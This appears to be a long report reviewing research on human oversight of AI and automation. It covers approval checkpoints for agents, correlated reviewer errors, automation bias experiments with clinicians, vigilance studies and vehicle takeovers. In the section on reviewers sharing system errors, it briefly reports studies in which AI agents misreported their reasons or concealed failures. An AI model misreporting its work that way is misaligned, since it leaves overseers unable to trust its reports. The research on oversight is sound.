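Some AI agents ask for approval too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks after it has taken an irreversible action, the person is only being notified and has no control. For decisions too fast for a person, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests that an accountable person define in advance a set of reversible actions that the system may take at full speed. Any other action would need approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the system may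 not take the action.

For long tasks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes setting approval points by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them for agents that have proved reliable. To prove reliability, an organisation must do a lot of checking. By Lijo's calculation, it must check 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Approval points can also slow work so much that managers remove them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore recommends that an agent pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and continue with the rest.

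### When the reviewer shares the system's errors

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in a test may catch far fewer of the errors the system actually makes. Suppose a system processes 9,000 simple claims and 1,000 complicated ones in a day, and makes 20 errors on the simple claims and 80 on the complicated ones. The reviewer also finds the complicated claims harder, and misses 80% of the errors in them, compared with 10% of the errors in simple claims.

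If the office tested the reviewer by planting errors at random across all claims, she would miss 17% of the planted errors, so the office would expect her to miss 17 of the system's 100 errors. She would actually miss 66, with 2 on the simple claims and 64 on the complicated ones.

Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

P(escape) = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

For each case, b is the chance that the system makes an error and t is the chance that the reviewer would miss it. E is the average over all cases, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same cases. In the example, the product of the averages is 0.17% and the covariance is 0.49%, so most of the missed errors occur because the system and the reviewer tend to fail on the same claims.

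The classic evidence comes from software, where Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately by different people also fail separately. According to Ghanem, the 27 programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent such shared failures. Ghanem also reports that in a recent repetition, 48 programs written by AI coding agents had many failures in common, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so some variety helps even without full independence.

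A caseworker and a detector learn in different ways, so they should have different blind spots, but the office can easily undo this advantage. If her screen shows only the detector's data, errors in that data will mislead her too, as with the claimant's false second job. Seeing the score before she forms a view may also sway her judgement. An AI agent's account of its own work is a particularly poor basis for review. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents misreported the reasons for their actions or concealed failures. Hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded her own opinion would make her more independent of the system, but she would still rely on its data.

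### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the research gives little reason to think people can do what any of these policies require.

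Green's second argument is that the rules also do harm by making a flawed tool look safe enough to use. He discusses State v. Loomis (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again, at sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it may change one, the court must still address the concerns about errors and bias.

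Oversight rules also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators who had relied on the match, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose and supplied the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's similar warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

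Frequent disagreement with a system is a bad test of good review. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer overrides 5% of its decisions, at least four in five of those overrides are mistaken. Yet some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system as a rubber stamp. If a system needs constant overriding, Green recommends improving it or no longer using it.

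Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses should be banned outright, and decisions that need a lot of individual discretion are poor candidates. If people are to oversee the system, the agency must show by experiment that they can, ideally first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. He cites as a model for cities a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

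Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check after a live pilot, which shows that such a test can stop a system before it is in full use. But a council vote cannot correct a later error in one claimant's income record, and a council might approve a popular system that treats a minority badly. Green wants agencies to assume that human review does not work until they have evidence that it does, though he does not propose abolishing it.

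### What Green's critics can reply

One reply is that nobody should expect a single reviewer to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight: people who correct individual outputs, developers who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff who enforce legal duties. A caseworker may never realise that the detector misjudges seasonal workers, while a developer could see it in a month of results. If each layer independently misses 40% of errors, 6.4% get past all three, but if all three rely on the same false data, as many as 40% could. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight also depends on how people work together, and worries that a convincing AI answer will discourage professionals from asking a colleague. Gaube and colleagues concede that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and can turn overseers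 into scapegoats.

Human review may also have value beyond accuracy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that it gives the affected person somebody who can answer for the decision and consider individual circumstances. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has been caring for siblings at home. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. This is a strong argument for letting claimants speak to someone with the power to change the outcome, but it gives little support to a process in which a reviewer approves a case in 25 seconds without contacting the claimant.

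Appeals also make it easier for reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose 150 people contest the system's decisions and 50 of them, or one in three, are right. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would correct 30 decisions, so they could wrongly overturn up to 30% of the 100 correct decisions before doing more harm than good. Claimants may also bring evidence the system never had. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that help may come too late.

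The most optimistic reply is that better design can make overseers effective. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's, regularly do the work unaided, and rotate between tasks. They would also plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge had already proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, but she warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors might have the same effect if reviewers mistake them for the system's own.

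Green accepts that some improvement is likely and says that how much is an open empirical question. He doubts that design can solve the whole problem, partly because judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, and partly because excellent review would not justify a system that is unjust even when accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also think better tools are not enough if employers reward speed. To form her own judgement first, a reviewer has to read the whole file, so an office that uses this method for all 10,000 cases must still pay for at least the 500 hours.

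## Experiments on people who review AI outputs

Green left open how much human review could improve with better design. Researchers have since run many relevant experiments, mostly with doctors. They take cases with known answers, attach AI advice to each, make sure some of the advice is wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. A welfare office can rarely measure this in its own caseworkers because it does not know which of their decisions were mistaken.

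### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how likely a scan is to show cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

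| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that checked them only while the system worked properly could not have told the inexperienced from the very experienced. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The radiologists did not rate the same scans without suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder scans.

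Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23.3% when they saw the mark. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both cases. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

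An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 test cases included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. For the cancers the AI missed, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The readers seem to have treated an unmarked scan as a sign that they could relax.

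### Physicians who had taken a course

Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and employers will mostly try to achieve this through training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

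Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors must have fallen by about 28 points.

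Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information and need not involve special deference to machines. The trial's design supports their objection. No participants worked without AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received on the same cases. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had made that comparison in 2021, giving physicians identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

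"Automation bias" may therefore be the wrong name for much of what these experiments measure. If doctors defer to confident advice from any source, a course on the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem. The source still matters because a widely used AI system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that runs it, and so mislead far more doctors than a mistaken colleague would.

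The trial also cannot show that the course was useless. It had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers in Beijing tested a working AI detector that made its own mistakes. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI cases, once with the detector and once without, at least two weeks apart. Half the clinicians used the detector first. The screen showed how confident the detector was in each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on it when its confidence was low.

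The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the detector. The detector alone was right on about 91% of the readings. Each clinician read every case with and without the detector, so the published counts also show what happened when clinician and detector disagreed.

| Detector | Clinician alone | Share of all 8,000 readings | Clinician right when using the detector |
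|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | 99.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 76% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 38% |

The clinicians nearly always accepted the detector's answer when it corrected a mistake of theirs, and they kept a correct diagnosis three times out of four when the detector contradicted it. Overall, they were right on two-thirds of the cases the detector got wrong and overturned only 0.7% of its correct answers. At this detector's error rate, they would have had to overturn about 6.7% of its correct answers to cancel out the benefit of catching its errors.

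This result is much better than the one for mammograms, and several differences could explain it. The clinicians had the patient's history and examination results as well as the scan. The question was close to yes or no, while BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories. The detector's mistakes also tended to come with low confidence, which the screen displayed. But the clinicians still did worst where the detector's confidence was lowest, so the warnings did not fully work.

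General orthopaedic surgeons improved the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, while sports medicine experts went from 96.5% to 98.2%. The general surgeons were also the easiest to mislead. If a hospital took the detector away to protect its least experienced staff from the detector's errors, they would lose far more correct diagnoses than they gained.

In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the detector adopted its wrong answer. These readings made up 45.5% of all the mistakes made with the detector in use. Yet in interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, and one said the AI's mistakes were obvious. An employer that surveys its overseers about automation bias should not put much weight on their answers.

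### Recruiters and bank staff

The largest experiment outside medicine, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025), tested whether reviewers would block discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a "fair" AI system, trained without protected characteristics such as gender and nationality, or a generic system that discriminated.

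The Centre's two public summaries appear to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as a belief that people of some nationalities are more reliable. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were equally likely to follow advice from either system.

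Both summaries can be true, because the 2024 one describes how much the advice influenced decisions, while the 2025 one compares the two systems. For example, a recruiter who changes her mind to match one recommendation in ten, whichever system it comes from, largely ignores the advice and also follows fair and unfair advice equally. The advice in the experiment must have had some influence, since the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias by nationality.

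The remark about discriminatory preferences needs a similar correction. In the full results, participants' preferences shaped their choices about as much with AI as without it. The level of discrimination stayed roughly the same, which means participants were not using the override to discriminate more than they would have alone.

Having a professional check the discriminatory system's advice did not prevent discrimination, which is a practical concern for banks and employers. Training the system differently had some effect on the outcome, at least for gender. However, leaving gender out of the training data is a weak form of fairness, because a career break or a choice of degree can reveal much of the same information.

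In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said that when their own sense of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Sterz and colleagues would count this as a lack of fitting intentions, and no improvement to the interface would fix it. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, which an employer could provide fairly cheaply.

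### Making reviewers judge first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a system that was breaking down.

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students and 30 qualified physicians. After learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, they each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were correct in the first ten sounds, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten.

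Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that judged each sound before seeing the AI's output, the accuracy of those initial judgments did not decline, so harder sounds and fatigue do not explain the drop. These participants abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's output.

In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, no better than chance, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 14 points either way, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first does harm. It also shows no sign of the expected benefit.

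Schlicker and colleagues find a possible explanation in participants' ratings during the experiment, where confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI. A physician who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate can doubt either the system or their own skill at interpreting heart sounds, and many seem to have doubted their skill. If so, the advertised accuracy was part of the problem. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 noticed it even when the researchers asked.

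In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so every correct first answer disagreed with it. A hospital that logged people's first answers alongside the AI's could have seen disagreement rise sharply within a few dozen cases, even though hardly any of the people disagreeing had noticed a change. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to watch for malfunctions across many cases, because they are better placed to do so than a physician under time pressure.

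Judging first may also help in other settings. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported earlier that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. Judging first might also preserve diagnostic skill over the years, an effect that an experiment with 40 heart sounds could not detect.

### Traffic lights and withheld advice

Another approach is to tell reviewers which advice to distrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families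 rated each recommendation, and the light showed their average rating.

The group with the lights scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the planted errors lowered scores as much as in the earlier trial, the lights prevented about half of that drop.

The term "nudge" understates this intervention. A nudge normally changes how people pay attention without telling them anything new about the case, but the lights gave the physicians a second opinion from three other machines. The trial did not test the lights and the benchmark figure separately. The lights probably accounted for most of the effect, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and could not show which three recommendations were wrong.

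The result therefore depends on how well the three models spot errors. Another model may catch an error that researchers plant in ChatGPT's text more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, because different models can share gaps. When they do, the light turns green above a wrong diagnosis, and the physician has even less reason to question it.

An office could go further and withhold doubtful advice. The researchers who ran the knee experiment estimated that if the detector had given no diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead, it would have misled clinicians 41.7% less often and corrected them only 3.2% less often. Total mistakes would have fallen much less, from 290 to 265, because most mistakes had other causes or came from other scans. The simulation reused the clinicians' earlier answers, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same data they tested it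 on, so a new group of clinicians would probably benefit less.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, study a related method that uses a second model to decide which predictions to hide from clinicians. They focus mainly on predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients. The method makes sense for the welfare office's detector, which misjudges seasonal workers. If the office hid the score on those workers' claims, caseworkers would have to assess the claims from the file, and the detector's error would be less likely to affect their decisions. But someone would first have to discover that the detector misjudges seasonal workers.

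### Explanations

Developers often propose that AI systems explain their outputs so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the result.

The evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus saliency maps. When the AI's output was deliberately wrong, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases without the maps and about 17% with them. This is a large reduction, but the study included only six radiologists at one centre.

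Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues ran a larger randomised experiment (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and others with either a standard model or one the researchers had made systematically biased. The standard model improved their accuracy. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between these two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

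The larger experiment deserves more weight. It also fits a general worry about explanations that developers compute after the fact. Sánchez points out that such explanations only approximate what the model did, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A plausible explanation may make a reviewer trust the output more without making her better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

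An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it. A radiologist, for example, can look at the patch of tissue the AI system highlighted and see whether there is a lump.

### When people and AI do better together

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

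Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were equally unlikely to receive a false alarm. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings, at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial rules out an increase of more than 18% with AI. Sánchez, citing an earlier analysis of the same trial, notes that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

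The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. At the other group's rates, the AI group would have had about 75 fewer cancers found at screening, but only about 11 more interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced later or never caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

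The trial tested a whole way of organising work and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. Much of the benefit may come from the system assigning two readers to the mammograms that seemed most likely to need them. A radiologist could also check a marked area quickly by looking at it.

Open-ended diagnosis has gone less well. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference tools alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a wider gap between model and physician could make this problem worse.

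Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. It also did worse when the task was to choose between options, as it is for most high-risk systems, than when the task was to create something, such as a text.

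A likely reason for this pattern is that people who are better at the task than the AI can tell when to accept its advice, while people who are worse at it have to guess. The heart-sound experiment fits the average result in all four blocks. In the first block, the participants and the AI together did worse than the AI alone, and in the other three they did worse than the participants had done unaided. The knee experiment is an exception, since the detector was slightly better than the average clinician, yet clinicians using the detector did better than either alone. The detector and the clinicians had different weaknesses, and the clinicians could often tell whether to trust the detector's judgment or their own.

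Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. An office should decide in advance which standard it will use. The welfare office could meet the second with a poor detector that its caseworkers mostly ignore, and claimants would be no worse off than before the office bought it. To meet the first, the caseworkers must correct the system more often than they make its results worse.

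### How far the results apply to real work

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a system that anyone would put into service.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram ratings | 30% | A simulated system |
| Mammograms with eye tracking | Up to 47% | Cases chosen to include many errors |
| Physicians with planted errors | 50% | Researchers altered ChatGPT-4o's advice |
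| Physicians with traffic lights | 50% | Researchers planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice |
| Heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | Researchers edited the AI's answers |
| Knee scans | 9% | The detector's own mistakes |

Researchers have a practical reason to include more AI errors in an experiment than reviewers would see in normal work. Dratsch and colleagues included 12 errors in 40 scans. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 scans to see that many errors, and few hospitals would release the study's 27 radiologists for that long.

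It is hard to tell which way the high error rates distort the results. People who meet an error every few minutes have more reason to become suspicious, so reviewers of a reliable system might catch a smaller share of its errors. But researchers often choose or invent plausible errors, while some real errors are absurd and easy to spot. The experiments give good evidence that experienced professionals can follow wrong advice, but a hospital should not use 45.5% or any other figure from them as an estimate for its own staff.

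The participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong, which may have made them careless. In real work, though, Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and lack of time to make oversight harder. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had no access to the patient or to other test results, which might have exposed the error in a clinic.

Experiments that last an hour or two also cannot show what happens to skills over months. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on this. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. This drop fits Bainbridge's argument. But the study compared the three months before the change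 with the three months after, without random assignment, so a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

Finally, in nearly all the medical experiments, reviewers saw genuine evidence and only the AI's advice was wrong. A radiologist who doubted a suggestion could look at the real scan. The exception is the last block of the heart-sound experiment, in which the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. Participants could have noticed the mismatch, but most did not report that anything was wrong with the system. A caseworker reading a claimant's file that falsely lists a second job has no such mismatch to notice.

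## Simulator and laboratory studies of people who monitor automation

In the experiments on AI advice, researchers asked reviewers to decide each case. A human on the loop gets no such prompt and must notice problems unaided. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens, control rooms and cars.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

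Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps, and they had to report each jump. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tested remedies, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A telephone call one hour into the watch, urging the person to try harder, sharply improved performance. Telling people in advance to be especially alert at a certain time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes the call's success to the interruption. But the call both interrupted and encouraged people, so this test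 can't separate the two effects.

A watcher can miss more signals for two quite different reasons: being less able to tell signals from everything else, or being less willing to report one. Researchers separate the two with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals wrongly reported, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a caseworker monitors the fraud detector's decisions on a dashboard.

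| | Wrong decisions she flags | Correct decisions she flags | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Later, if she has become more cautious | 67% | 2% | 2.49 |
| Later, if she has become less able to tell them apart | 67% | 5% | 2.08 |

A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. Part of that fall may come from how researchers measured sensitivity. In many of these tasks, people rarely raise false alarms, so when they become more cautious, their hit rate falls but their false-alarm rate cannot drop much further. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that has not occurred.

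McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, avoided this problem by varying how strong the signals were and fitting a curve to the responses. They tested 356 people on a fast, difficult task meant to wear down sensitivity. They found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, but people became more cautious and their attention lapsed more often. Klein and Feltmate still think ruling out sensitivity losses in every kind of task would be a mistake. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline. They point to new experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced it, which is hard to explain if people have run out of mental energy.

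What an employer can do about growing caution depends on its cause. One explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals, then adjust how often they report one to match how often signals seem to occur. If so, the caseworker will become less willing to report errors as the fraud detector improves. The National Academies chapter reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. This gives some support to planting known errors, at least during training.

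### From doing to watching

An overseer who notices a signal must still understand it. The engineer Mica Endsley calls this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a caseworker with good situation awareness might see that the number of high scores has doubled overnight, realise that the tax office has sent last year's incomes, and foresee that wrong letters will go out on Monday.

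Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, argue that people lose this awareness when they move from controlling a process to watching it. They tested ten levels of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate boxes moving across a screen before the boxes reached its centre. Each level divided four jobs differently between the person and the computer: monitoring the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to manage alone. In others the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked the students what was happening.

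The students recovered better from failures if they had still been carrying out actions themselves, one box at a time, than if they had been working at levels that involved queuing boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think planning ahead drew the students' attention away from the present.

More surprisingly, students' answers to the awareness questions showed that they understood the situation better at four of the more automated levels, including full automation, than under manual control. This was probably because they had less to do and more time to look. Understanding was the only aspect of awareness that differed between levels. So a person can understand a system fairly well and still be slow to take it over. Each trial lasted only ten minutes, though, which is too short for anyone to become really bored or forget a skill.

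Later researchers pooled 18 experiments of this kind and found that more automation generally improved performance while the system worked and worsened it when the system failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported no such trade-off among professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens and colleagues object that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test.

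Jamieson and Skraaning reply to another critic that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results can't predict what will happen in a control room. If they are right, their own result is also a poor guide to other workplaces, such as welfare offices, where staff have neither the nuclear operators' years of simulator training nor their detailed emergency procedures.

### Taking back control of a car

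Some cars drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers, many of them simulator studies. It draws on an earlier meta-analysis of 520 cases, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

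This range exists partly because researchers disagree about what to time. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure until the first conscious input, usually when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%. They prefer this measure because the time drivers take to grab the wheel hardly varies with the situation, which suggests that grabbing it is a reflex.

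An experiment with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), fits this explanation. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect this time. But the gap and the other car's acceleration did affect how long drivers then needed to get their own car under control. Even a deliberate turn of the wheel doesn't prove that the driver has understood the danger, since drivers can turn the wrong way.

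Distracted drivers take longer to take over from automation, especially if the distracting task is mentally demanding. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (2022), researchers tracked where 20 people looked during a takeover, and those who had been using their phones were the least aware of the traffic.

Drivers who get very little warning respond quickly but tend to overreact. With more warning, they take longer to respond, drive more steadily and crash less. Beyond a certain point, extra time adds little safety, and drivers may dismiss an early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how much time the particular driver will need in the situation and add a buffer, though they acknowledge that the idea needs more research.

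A fixed warning time based on the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers, because some are much slower than most. Suppose takeover times average 2.72 seconds, have a median of 2.3 seconds, and follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of high values. Nearly four in ten drivers would then need more than 2.72 seconds, and about one in twenty would need six seconds or more.

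Some real cars give far less warning than that. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late to keep the car in its lane.

Takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. If many of those drivers were professional test drivers, they would have been much readier to take over than a commuter watching a film.

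### One person, several systems

Automation saves more labour if one person can supervise several drones, delivery vehicles or AI agents. Robotics researchers estimate the upper limit with a ratio called fan-out:

fan-out = (N + I)/I

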